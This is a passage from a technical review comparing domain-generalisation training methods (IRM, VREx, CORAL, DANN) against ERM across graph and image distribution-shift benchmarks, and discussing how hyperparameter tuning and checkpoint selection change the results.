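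The coloured digits left much more room for improvement. ERM reached 77% without a shift, but only 28% under covariate shift and 43% under concept shift. None of the four methods beat it by more than 1.7 points under covariate shift or 0.4 points under concept shift. GSAT, a graph method that learns which parts of each graph matter for the label, did better on the same data, with 35.6% under covariate shift and 47.6% under concept shift.

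Weak penalties may be part of the explanation. For their 2022 results on these digits, Gui and colleagues tried VREx penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, far below the range Krueger and colleagues had searched on Coloured MNIST. At a weight of 0.01, VREx is almost the same as ERM. However, the leaderboard's wider search hardly changed the scores, so weak penalties are probably not the whole explanation.

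### IRM's lead on SST2

IRM's result on SST2 fits the theory best. IRM beat ERM by 4.5 points under concept shift and by only 0.2 under covariate shift, where it should have nothing to correct. VREx, whose penalty also uses the labels, did not improve on ERM under concept shift.

Gui and colleagues' 2022 results give more detail on how IRM achieved this. They evaluated two checkpoints from each run, one chosen using data similar to the training data and the other using validation data in which the link between length and sentiment had changed.

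| Accuracy on the concept split of SST2 | ERM | IRM | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, checkpoint chosen on familiar data | 67.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Test data, checkpoint chosen on shifted data | 72.4% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Familiar data, checkpoint chosen on shifted data | 93.8% | 82.9% | 90.5% |

IRM leads only when shifted data are available to choose the checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint cannot explain all of that lead, because ERM's checkpoint was chosen by the same rule. But the selected IRM model also scored 10.9 points below ERM on familiar data. Ignoring sentence length should not lower accuracy that much, since ERM reached 91.6% on the version of SST2 without a shift, where length has no built-in link to sentiment. IRM therefore seems to have also learned less about the content of the sentences.

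The penalty weight may explain why this gain is so rare. The 2022 search selected the largest available IRM weight, 10, on the concept split of SST2, but the smallest on 14 of the 20 graph-level splits with a shift. Because the penalty was weak on those 14 splits, IRM's similarity to ERM there is little evidence of what a strong penalty would do.

### IRM's failure on ZINC

ZINC is a regression task in which a network predicts a number related to a molecule's solubility. The score is the mean absolute error, so lower is better. When the test molecules were larger than those in training, IRM's error on the leaderboard was 0.698, three times ERM's 0.232. The standard deviation between runs was 0.281 for IRM and 0.007 for ERM. In the concept split for molecule size, IRM and ERM had almost equal errors, at 0.134 and 0.133.

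This failure does not follow from the IRM principle, since IRM should at worst be no help under covariate shift. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reran the methods with three seeds and found a similar gap on larger molecules, with an error of 0.584 for IRM and 0.233 for ERM. On molecules of familiar sizes, both had an error of 0.122, so in that rerun IRM had learned the task but could not generalize to larger molecules.

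In the same study, IRM did badly even on familiar data from ReactionOOD, a benchmark of chemical reactions with covariate and concept splits. Its error on that data was 2.6 to 7.2 times ERM's across all ten splits, so it had not learned the task under either shift. VREx also did badly on several splits, while CORAL and DANN mostly stayed close to ERM.

The scale of the targets may be the reason. If the loss is the squared error, multiplying all targets and predictions by 10 multiplies the risk by 100, but IRM's squared gradient and VREx's variance by 10,000. With the same penalty weight, the penalty is then 100 times stronger relative to the risk. The penalties of CORAL and DANN compare only features, so they do not depend on the scale of the targets in this way. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and rescaling the targets before training would test it. Target scale would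 not explain IRM's underfitting on the concept split of HIV-size, which is a classification task.

### Why DANN might gain under concept shift

On HIV-size, DANN beat ERM by about 3.2 points under each shift. The gain under covariate shift is expected from a method that aligns features, although DANN was 1.3 points behind ERM on that split in the 2022 results. The gain under concept shift is harder to explain, because DANN's penalty doesn't use the labels and so can't measure whether the link between size and activity differs across environments. On SST2, DANN also gained 1.2 points under concept shift. GOOD does not include experiments that would identify the cause, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

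The concept splits may contain some covariate shift that DANN can use. When Gui and colleagues build these splits from real molecules, they fill the last environment with the molecules left over from the others, so the mix of sizes may differ between environments. If it does, DANN can distinguish environments by molecule size and will train the network to ignore size, as it would in a covariate split.

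This would explain why DANN's gain on HIV-size is the same under both shifts. It also fits DANN's lack of gain on the concept splits of Motif and the coloured digits, where the designers control how often each feature value occurs. But DANN scored 0.8 points below ERM on a concept split of the HIV data based on molecular scaffolds instead of size, so it does not always gain on real data. A simple check would be to measure how well a classifier can identify the environment from molecule size alone.

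Another possibility is that DANN acts as a general regulariser. The reversed gradient disturbs training, which may slow memorisation of the training examples even if the environments contain no useful information. On both SST2 and HIV-size, DANN's lead under concept shift disappears when the checkpoint is chosen on familiar data. On HIV-size, DANN then scores 43.3 and ERM 44.8, both worse than chance. Adversarial training may therefore produce a better checkpoint at some point in the run without making the final model more robust. Retraining DANN with randomly assigned environment labels would show whether it needs the real ones.

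The similar correlations in the training environments may explain why IRM and VREx gain so little under concept shift, but not why DANN beats ERM.

### Almost no differences in node-level tasks

The four methods are even harder to tell apart in the node-level tasks. The table gives each method's average difference from ERM, in percentage points, over the seven splits of each kind in the 2022 results.

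| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | −0.37 | +0.45 |
| VREx | +0.18 | +0.09 |
| CORAL | 0.00 | +0.12 |
| DANN | +0.31 | −0.09 |

The differences for IRM and DANN have the predicted signs, but a few splits account for most of each difference. On Twitch, a network of gamers, IRM gained 1.9 points under concept shift and lost 1.7 under covariate shift. DANN's largest gain was 1.6 points, on the covariate split of CBAS. CBAS is a synthetic graph with only 70 test nodes, so this is about one more correctly classified node per run. On the eight splits of the citation networks Cora and Arxiv, all four methods were within 0.7 points of ERM.

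These small differences are consistent with the proof by Wang, Wang and colleagues that the IRMv1 and VREx penalties do not determine how many steps of neighbours a network should use. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, did better and had the best result on 6 of the 14 node-level splits. But it ran on a modified network, so its advantage may not come from the training method.

Changing how ERM is trained can have a far larger effect than adding any of the four penalties. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) retrained ERM on the seven node-level covariate splits, using three seeds and a different training pipeline. ERM reached 49.1% on CBAS, compared with 76.0% in the 2022 results. On the Arxiv split by publication year, it reached 44.8% instead of 71.1%, because training did not converge within the 120-epoch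 limit. Much of a new method's lead over such a baseline may come from the baseline's poor training.

### Reprinted scores and new runs

Many later papers include the four methods in their tables, but these tables are not always independent evidence. For example, the scores for ERM, IRM, VREx and CORAL on six GOOD splits in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) are identical to the leaderboard's, including the standard deviations.

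*Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-Based Out-of-Distribution Augmentation* (Wang, Chang and Lin, 2024) reports some averages that match the 2022 paper and others that match the leaderboard. On the covariate split of HIV-size, ERM's average matches the 2022 paper and DANN's matches the leaderboard. DANN therefore appears 2.4 points ahead of ERM, a gap found in neither source.

Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, retrained the methods on four of GOOD's covariate splits. They averaged each score over four runs and chose checkpoints using only in-distribution data. They also varied the network. The table compares vGIN, in which nodes pass information to their neighbours and to one shared extra node, with GPS, which combines message passing between neighbours with attention between all pairs of nodes.

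| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST, vGIN | 28.7 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| CMNIST, GPS | 87.0 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| Motif-basis, vGIN | 47.2 | 41.0 | 35.1 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Motif-basis, GPS | 92.2 | 92.2 | 68.0 | 92.2 | 90.3 |
| Motif-size, vGIN | 37.2 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 33.9 |
| Motif-size, GPS | 84.2 | 82.9 | 65.1 | 78.3 | 74.0 |
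| SST2-length, vGIN | 69.6 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 74.3 | 77.6 |
| SST2-length, GPS | 80.9 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 80.4 |

With vGIN, either CORAL or DANN had the best score on every split, as expected if feature alignment helps under covariate shift. On Motif-basis, DANN beat ERM by 11.5 points, whereas on the leaderboard it trailed ERM by 12.3. The two experiments differ in the network and the choice of checkpoint, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order. For Motif, Gui and colleagues had left out the shared node because it interfered with training. Niv and Rabin do not report the spread between runs.

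The advantage of alignment disappears with GPS. CORAL and DANN never beat ERM by more than 0.2 points, and DANN fell 10.2 points behind on Motif-size. Switching from vGIN to GPS while keeping ERM raised accuracy on the coloured digits by 58 points, whereas the largest gain from any of the four methods with vGIN was 17 points. Attention alone did not produce this improvement, since a network with attention but no message passing reached only 23.4% on the digits with ERM.

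VREx did especially badly with GPS on Motif-basis. Its accuracy on in-distribution data was also 13 points below ERM's, so much of the problem arose in training rather than from the new base graphs. Niv and Rabin tested only covariate splits, so it is unclear whether a better network would also remove IRM's lead on the concept split of SST2.

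## Results across datasets, mixed shifts and stronger shifts

In GOOD, both shifts come from the same feature of the same data. Ye and colleagues instead ran 16 algorithms, including ERM and all four methods, on seven existing image datasets. Diversity shift dominates four of the datasets and correlation shift the other three. No algorithm consistently beat ERM under both kinds of shift.

### OoD-Bench accuracy on seven datasets

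OfficeHome contains artwork, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of everyday objects. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in several places.

For each method and dataset, Ye and colleagues ran three searches of 20 random hyperparameter settings and kept the best result from each search. The table gives the mean of these three accuracies in per cent, with its standard error in brackets. The first four rows are the diversity-shift datasets.

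| Dataset | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 (0.0) | 81.1 (0.3) | 81.8 (0.1) | 81.6 (0.6) | 81.1 (0.4) |
| OfficeHome | 63.3 (0.2) | 63.0 (0.2) | 63.5 (0.1) | 63.8 (0.3) | 62.9 (0.6) |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 (0.9) | 42.0 (1.8) | 40.7 (0.7) | 38.3 (0.7) | 39.5 (0.2) |
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 (0.1) | 95.0 (0.4) | 94.1 (0.3) | 94.2 (0.3) | 94.9 (0.0) |
| Coloured MNIST | 29.9 (0.9) | 60.2 (2.4) | 56.3 (1.9) | 30.0 (0.5) | 24.5 (0.8) |
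| CelebA | 87.2 (0.6) | 85.4 (1.2) | 87.3 (0.2) | 86.3 (0.5) | 86.0 (0.4) |
| NICO | 72.1 (1.6) | 73.3 (2.1) | 71.5 (2.3) | 70.8 (1.0) | 69.4 (1.7) |

The large gains are all on Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, none of the four methods beat ERM by more than 1.2 points.

CORAL and DANN lost most on Terra Incognita, 4.3 and 3.1 points respectively. Without that dataset, the average accuracies of all five methods under diversity shift differ by at most 0.3 points. Label shift is a likely cause of the losses. Cameras in different places photograph animals in different proportions, and alignment forces errors when class frequencies differ. Retraining with balanced classes at each camera would test this.

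### Testing the ranking score

In Ye and colleagues' ranking score, a method gets +1 on a dataset if its mean accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is within the bar. On Terra Incognita, for example, ERM's bar runs from 41.7% to 43.5%, so IRM gets 0 and VREx gets −1.

The table compares the published totals with two recalculations. One leaves out Coloured MNIST. The other applies a stricter rule, which counts a difference only if it exceeds twice the combined standard error of the two means.

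| Method | Diversity shift, published | Diversity shift, stricter rule | Correlation shift, published | Correlation shift, no Coloured MNIST | Correlation shift, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VREx | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| DANN | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

In the published totals, VREx and IRM do better under correlation shift than under diversity shift, while CORAL and DANN do better under diversity shift, as the theory predicts. Much of this pattern depends on Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, IRM and CORAL tie at −1 under correlation shift, and none of the four methods has a positive total under either shift.

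On Coloured MNIST, random guessing would score 50% and beat ERM, which scores 29.9% because it relies on colour. MMD, a method that aligns whole feature distributions, gets its +1 for beating ERM with 50.7%. IRM and VREx do better than chance but stay well below the 75% that a classifier using only shape can reach.

The score also doesn't reflect the size of a difference. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to 0.0, so CORAL's 81.6% counts as a win over ERM's 81.5%, even though CORAL's standard error is 0.6. That win cancels CORAL's 4.3-point loss on Terra Incognita. MMD and CORAL were within 0.1 points of each other on three of the four diversity-shift datasets, but because of a 0.7-point gap on Camelyon17, MMD's total is +2 and CORAL's is 0.

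Chance can produce many of these points. If a method were exactly as good as ERM and its results varied just as much, the difference between their means would have a standard error 1.4 times ERM's, and the method's mean would fall outside ERM's error bar about 48% of the time. Over four datasets, the total for such a method would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a total of −1 is very weak evidence that a method is worse than ERM. VREx's rise from −1 to +1 is also about the size that chance would produce. Ye and colleagues warn that the score does not show whether one algorithm is definitely better than another.

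Under the stricter rule, only six of the 28 comparisons with ERM still count. They are the gains of IRM and VREx on Coloured MNIST, DANN's drop there, the drops of CORAL and DANN on Terra Incognita, and VREx's 0.3-point gain on PACS.

### Coloured MNIST in later studies

The large gains on Coloured MNIST are also hard to reproduce. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built on the DomainBed and OoD-Bench code and also ran three searches of 20 settings. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* used five seeds and 5,000 images per training environment. All three studies tuned on data from the test distribution. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

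| Method | Ye and colleagues | Kaur and colleagues | *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 30.9 | 27.2 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 50.0 | 21.3 |
| VREx | 56.3 | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| CORAL | 30.0 | 28.5 | Not tested |
| DANN | 24.5 | 20.7 | Not tested |

ERM's accuracy is similar in all three studies, but VREx's lead of 26 points in the first disappears in the other two. IRM scored 50.0% in the second study, with a standard error of only 0.1, which suggests that it produced a model no better than guessing. A search can easily miss good settings if they are rare. If 1 in 20 settings works, for instance, a random search of 20 settings finds no working one 36% of the time.

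*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* attributes IRM's low score to enforcing the wrong kind of invariance. But the standard deviation between runs was 11 to 13 points, so the 5.9-point gap between IRM and ERM is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points. The small training set is another possible explanation, since Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM needed tens of thousands of images to beat ERM.

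The same study also compared ERM, IRM and VREx on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources. It froze a pretrained network and trained only the layers on top. IRM and VREx averaged within 0.7 points of ERM on each dataset, which agrees with the small differences Ye and colleagues found under diversity shift.

### DANN's better results in a controlled comparison

Wiles and colleagues tested IRM, CORAL and DANN, but not VREx, on six image datasets with five seeds per setting. Four of the datasets show simple objects or toys. The other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam, which is another collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

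| Shift | Most consistent method across datasets | Result for domain generalisation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation | No notable gain |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining on ImageNet | Most gave some improvement |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining and standard image augmentation | DANN did consistently well |

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. In the learned version, a generative network alters the images, for example by turning a red heart blue. Such recolouring breaks the link between colour and shape directly, whereas IRM has to infer from the training environments that the link is unstable.

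DANN's results match the theory better here than in OoD-Bench. It helped most when the inputs changed. Wiles and colleagues rate it the best of the more complex approaches overall, but it was rarely much better than simple augmentation.

Wiles and colleagues apply the domain generalisation methods to the attribute that shifts, which may explain DANN's success. When colour shifts, for example, DANN is trained to make the features independent of colour. In PACS, an environment is an artistic style, which combines many visual changes and may not isolate the feature that causes errors.

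Label shift, a difference in class frequencies between domains, may also affect the results. Camelyon17 has equal class frequencies across hospitals, and DANN and augmentation did best there when the test data came from new hospitals. On iWildCam, where the mix of animals is likely to differ between cameras, two plain architectures did best, a vision transformer and a simple multilayer network. In OoD-Bench, DANN likewise gave a small gain on Camelyon17 but a clear loss on Terra Incognita.

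A spurious correlation can create a similar problem for DANN. If most red shapes are hearts and most blue shapes are ellipses, the class frequencies differ sharply between colours. Making the features independent of colour then pushes the network to discard information about shape too, unless resampling first balances the combinations of colour and shape.

### Do methods that help under one shift help under others?

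*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others, even if it was designed for only one. This conclusion is based on more than 100,000 models trained with 26 algorithms, and it differs from that of Ye and colleagues.

The study covers 168 pairs of training and test sets. Of these, 165 come from five datasets with known attributes, which the researchers resampled to create spurious correlation, low-data drift, unseen data shift and combinations of the three. The other three pairs are Camelyon17, iWildCam and fMoW (satellite images). Of the four methods in this report, the study tests only IRM. It also tests CausIRL-C, which matches feature distributions with the CORAL loss and is the method in the study most similar to CORAL. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for networks trained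 from scratch and those pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method, all with ResNet-18 | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Real data, from scratch | Real data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| CausIRL-C | 64.2 | 82.0 | 54.4 | 68.1 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |

IRM did worse than ordinary training in every column, and its largest drop was 14 points, on real data without pretraining. AutoAugment, which applies a fixed set of image transformations, gained 7 points on the controlled data without pretraining and 4 points with pretraining.

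Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of algorithms. The 2025 study includes several forms of augmentation, which also improved accuracy when there was no shift. A method that improves a network generally will tend to help under every shift, even if it doesn't address the cause of any of them. Ye and colleagues mostly compare specialised training methods whose effects are small outside Coloured MNIST, so their ranking can easily change between groups of datasets.

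Their own scores don't show a consistent trade-off either. Across the 15 algorithms other than ERM, the correlation between the diversity-shift total and the correlation-shift total is −0.11. Performance under one shift therefore barely predicts performance under the other, although noise in the totals could hide a modest positive or negative relationship.

Both studies mostly use ResNet-18, so the backbone is not the main difference between them. Ye and colleagues start from ImageNet weights except on NICO and Coloured MNIST, while the 2025 study reports results with and without pretraining. IRM performed worse than ordinary training either way.

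A more important difference is in the training environments. On Coloured MNIST, IRM has two training environments in which colour predicts the label with different accuracy. The 2025 study controls the shift between one training set and one test set, and in its spurious-correlation settings only 1% of the training images go against the correlation. If IRM's training groups all share that correlation, there is no difference between them for its penalty to act on. IRM's low average is therefore evidence against using it as a general remedy, but only weak evidence about how it performs when a feature predicts the label differently across training environments.

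The test sets also differ, because the correlation disappears in the controlled tests of 2025 but reverses in Coloured MNIST. A model that relies on the correlation therefore scores higher in the 2025 tests, which leaves less room for improvement.

### When two shifts occur together

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* finds that combined shifts are harder on average than single ones, but that most of the accuracy loss comes from the hardest shift in the combination. Spurious correlation was the hardest, followed by unseen data shift and low-data drift. Adding either of the other shifts to a spurious correlation hardly reduced accuracy further.

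Kaur and colleagues tested all four methods on combined shifts. In their coloured and rotated digits, the link between colour and label changes across environments, while rotation varies independently of the label. They did the same with lighting and camera angle in small NORB, a dataset of toy photographs. They also added weather effects to half the training images and all the test images in Waterbirds, where most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

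The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets. For Waterbirds, it gives the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model classifies least accurately.

| Shift | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9 (1.6) | 50.0 (0.1) | 30.3 (1.6) | 28.5 (0.8) | 20.7 (0.8) |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 (0.5) | 61.2 (0.3) | 62.1 (0.4) | 62.5 (0.7) | 61.9 (0.7) |
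| Digits, both | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.6 (6.7) | 23.3 (0.4) | 23.5 (1.1) | 32.0 (7.8) |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 (0.7) | 66.7 (1.5) | 64.7 (1.0) | 64.7 (0.5) | 64.6 (1.4) |
| Toys, camera angle | 78.6 (0.7) | 75.7 (0.4) | 77.6 (0.5) | 77.2 (0.7) | 78.6 (0.7) |
| Toys, both | 64.0 (1.2) | 61.7 (0.5) | 62.5 (1.6) | 62.9 (0.3) | 60.8 (0.7) |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0 (3.7) | 61.2 (5.2) | 68.8 (2.5) | 73.6 (4.8) | 78.5 (1.8) |
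| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0 (1.1) | 37.7 (1.7) | 38.1 (2.3) | 54.1 (3.0) | 55.5 (4.6) |

When both colour and rotation shifted, every existing algorithm scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Most had already failed on colour alone, and IRM had only matched chance, so combining the shifts did not make a successful method fail. On the toys, ERM lost only 1.5 points when the camera angle changed as well as the lighting. The digits and toys therefore support the finding that the harder shift causes most of the drop in performance, but Waterbirds does not, since adding the weather shift lowered ERM's score by 29 points.

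The Waterbirds results also contradict the first guess about the two families. The dataset's main shift is a spurious correlation, but DANN beat ERM by 12.5 points without the weather effects and 18.5 points with them. Both differences are at least three combined standard errors. CORAL beat ERM by 17.1 points with the weather effects, while IRM did not clearly improve on ERM in either version.

One possible explanation is that the backgrounds, unlike the colours in Coloured MNIST, are more common in some training environments than in others, so removing them makes the features easier to align. To test this, one could measure how well a classifier can identify the environment from the background alone.

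Kaur and colleagues argue that the right penalty depends on how the shifting attribute relates to the label. For example, features can be independent of rotation if rotation is unrelated to the label, but if the label influences colour, they should be independent of colour within each class. Other conditions can be needed when a third factor affects both the attribute and the label, or when the correlation comes from how people select the data. They prove that no single independence condition is valid for all these relationships, which rules out a universal penalty. The proof does not show which method will perform best on a particular dataset.

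CACM, the paper's own method, chooses a penalty for each attribute using information about that attribute and its relation to the label. It reached 54.1% on the digits with both shifts, 69.6% on the toys and 70.5% on Waterbirds. CACM also uses attribute labels, such as the lighting in each photograph, so its leads over the four methods do not come only from choosing the right penalty.

An experiment with different penalties on the toy photographs helps separate the benefit of having attribute labels from the benefit of choosing the right penalty. When only the lighting shifted, ERM scored 65.5%. Making the features independent of lighting, which is the wrong condition here, raised accuracy to 72.7%. Comparing photographs only within the same class gave 79.7%, and comparing them only within the same class and environment gave 85.4%. The attribute labels therefore helped even with the wrong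 penalty, but the right penalty added nearly 13 points more.

Comparing within environments mattered because the environments contained different toys. It added only 0.7 points on the coloured digits, where the mix of digits stays the same.

### Mild and strong versions of the same shift

Most benchmarks test only one strength of each shift, but the ranking of methods can change as the shift grows. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) created a covariate shift by adding random noise to MNIST digits at ten levels. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the faintest noise, then tested them on every level.

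The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the models that did best on clean digits. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Noise level | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| 3 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 57.7 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 34.9 |
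| 6 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 24.3 | 23.0 |

DANN trails ERM by one to two points up to level 2, then leads it from level 3 on. It would rank last of the five methods in a benchmark that tested only level 2, but second in one that tested only level 6. Its lead over ERM is uncertain because, at level 4, the ERM models varied by about 10 points and the DANN models by about 15.

CORAL has the highest average at every level from 2 to 6. Alignment should reduce the effect of noise, because the noise strength varies in training and is unrelated to the digit. But VREx also beats ERM at these levels, so the improvement isn't limited to alignment methods.

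The choice of network can matter more than the strength of the shift. The next table shows the three best models for each method, chosen by their accuracy at level 4, on a small four-layer network and the much larger ResNet-50.

| Network and noise level | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, level 4 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 90.1 |
| Small network, level 5 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| Small network, level 6 | 26.5 | 38.0 | 53.4 |
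| ResNet-50, level 4 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-50, level 5 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50, level 6 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 17.4 |

VREx leads ERM by 12 to 27 points on the small network but trails it by 33 to 52 points on ResNet-50. The data and the shift are the same, so neither can explain the reversal. A larger network can memorise the training data more easily, which would leave VREx little to penalise. That could explain why VREx does not help on ResNet-50, but not why it does so much worse than ERM, so VREx may also have made the larger network harder to train.

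Li and colleagues also found that adding more noise levels to the training data reduced the advantage of domain generalisation methods over ERM. When the training data cover more of the range, ERM has to extrapolate less. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' argument that ERM should do just as well once the training environments cover the likely test conditions.

Training on a strong shift does not always protect against milder ones. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled the noise levels in between. But networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits sometimes did worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained only on upright ones. Benchmarks therefore need to test each type of shift at several strengths.

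### Predicting which method will work

The OoD-Bench results suggest that knowing the type of shift is not enough to choose the best method. Using CORAL on the four diversity-shift datasets and VREx on CelebA and NICO gives an average accuracy of 72.8%, compared with 73.6% for ERM on all six. Choosing by shift type beats ERM only if Coloured MNIST is included in the average.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* tries to choose the penalty during training. It measures how far the current features violate three conditions, which correspond to IRM, feature alignment and feature alignment within each class. It then gives the most weight to the condition that the features violate least.

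On Coloured MNIST, the method usually chose alignment within each class and averaged 45.2%, which is 18 points above ERM but still below chance. On PACS, its choice varied with the held-out style, and a statistical test rejected all three conditions in every case. With a frozen network, the method beat ERM by 2 to 4 points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. But when the researchers trained the whole network and held out the PACS photographs, the method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. Photographs closely resemble the network's pretraining data, so this may be a poor test of the method.

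OOD-Chameleon, a selector that Jiang and Teney trained on hundreds or thousands of datasets, instead predicts the best algorithm for a new dataset without training the candidates on it. Its inputs are the three degrees of shift, the number of examples, the number of input dimensions, and a measure of how easily a network can pick up the spurious feature. An algorithm counts as suitable if its error on the worst group is within five percentage points of the best candidate's.

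The five candidates are ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling small groups, undersampling large groups, and logit adjustment, which makes the classifier leave a wider margin for small groups. None of them is IRM, VREx, CORAL or DANN.

The table gives worst-group error in per cent on new tasks. Jiang and Teney trained the selector for both rows on tasks from CelebA. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors.

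| Test tasks, ResNet-18 | Always ERM | Best fixed algorithm | Learned choice | Best choice for every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.8 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 44.9 |
| MetaShift | 47.1 | 40.1 | 39.0 | 36.4 |

The learned selector chose a suitable algorithm for 75% of the CelebA tasks and 81% of the MetaShift tasks. But on both datasets, using undersampling, the best fixed algorithm, on every task gave most of the improvement over ERM. The selector achieved 43% of the remaining possible gain on CelebA and 30% on MetaShift.

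A simple decision tree did almost as well as the neural selector, and its rules are easier to read. It favours undersampling when the shifts are severe and there is enough data, since undersampling throws away data and this matters less when there is plenty of it. It favours logit adjustment when there are few examples, and ERM or oversampling when the shifts are mild.

So the best algorithm is partly predictable for these five candidates, but extending the system to IRM, VREx, CORAL and DANN would require different information about each dataset. Suppose colour predicts the label 85% of the time in two training sets, each with two environments. In the first set, the rates are 80% and 90%, while in the second, the rate is 85% in both environments. OOD-Chameleon would receive the same degree of spurious correlation for both sets, but only the first has a difference between environments that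 IRM and VREx could use. For CORAL and DANN, the description would need to include how much the features and class frequencies differ between environments.

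## How tuning, model selection and pretraining change the order

Researchers usually train each method with several penalty weights and learning rates, save the network at several points in each run, and report one of the resulting models. The choice of data used to pick that model can affect the reported score more than the choice of method does.

### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. They compare three rules.

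| Where the validation data come from | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Hold back 20% of each training environment and pick the model with the highest accuracy on those images | The test data resemble the training data |
| Another environment | Leave out each training environment in turn, average the accuracy on the omitted ones, and retrain on all of them with the best settings | All environments, including the test one, come from a common population |
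| Test environment | Pick the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test environment | Labelled test data are available |

GOOD also offers selection on another environment, but it sets aside a separate shifted validation set instead of leaving out training environments in turn.

Selecting models on the test environment indicates what a method could achieve with good tuning, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark. They evaluate each method on the test data only 20 times, once per hyperparameter setting, and always use the final checkpoint, so the score can be too low as well as too high.

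No rule for selecting checkpoints without test data is always right, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. If two checkpoints disagree about some input, a test environment could consist of that input alone, and its label could make either checkpoint the better one. The training data cannot determine which is better. A selection rule therefore needs an assumption about the shift, as a penalty does.

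### Why validation on the training environments favours colour

On held-out Coloured MNIST training images, a colour classifier scores 85% on average and a shape classifier scores 75%. Validation on these images therefore favours the colour classifier, even though it scores only 10% at test.

IRM and VREx can succeed on this dataset only if their training accuracy falls. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports training-environment accuracy of 71.5% for the successful VREx model and 87.4% for ERM. Anyone who selects settings by training-environment accuracy will therefore choose ones at which the penalty has almost no effect.

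Under covariate shift, learning a misleading rule does not raise validation accuracy. If colour is unrelated to the label, for example, a network that ignores colour loses no validation accuracy. But a network that copes only with the colours in the training data scores just as well, because the validation images have the same colours, so validation accuracy cannot be used to choose between the two.

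In the 2022 GOOD results of Gui and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint on shifted validation data, rather than on data from the training distribution, helped ERM more under concept shift than under covariate shift. It raised the test score by an average of 3.4 points under concept shift and 0.7 points under covariate shift, across 15 splits of each kind. These averages exclude ZINC, where lower scores are better. Without the single largest gain, the average under concept shift is still 2.3 points.

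That largest gain was on HIV-size, the molecular dataset in which the number of atoms shifts.

| Shift and validation data | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift, familiar data | 44.8 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| Concept shift, shifted data | 63.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Covariate shift, familiar data | 58.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Covariate shift, shifted data | 59.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 58.7 |

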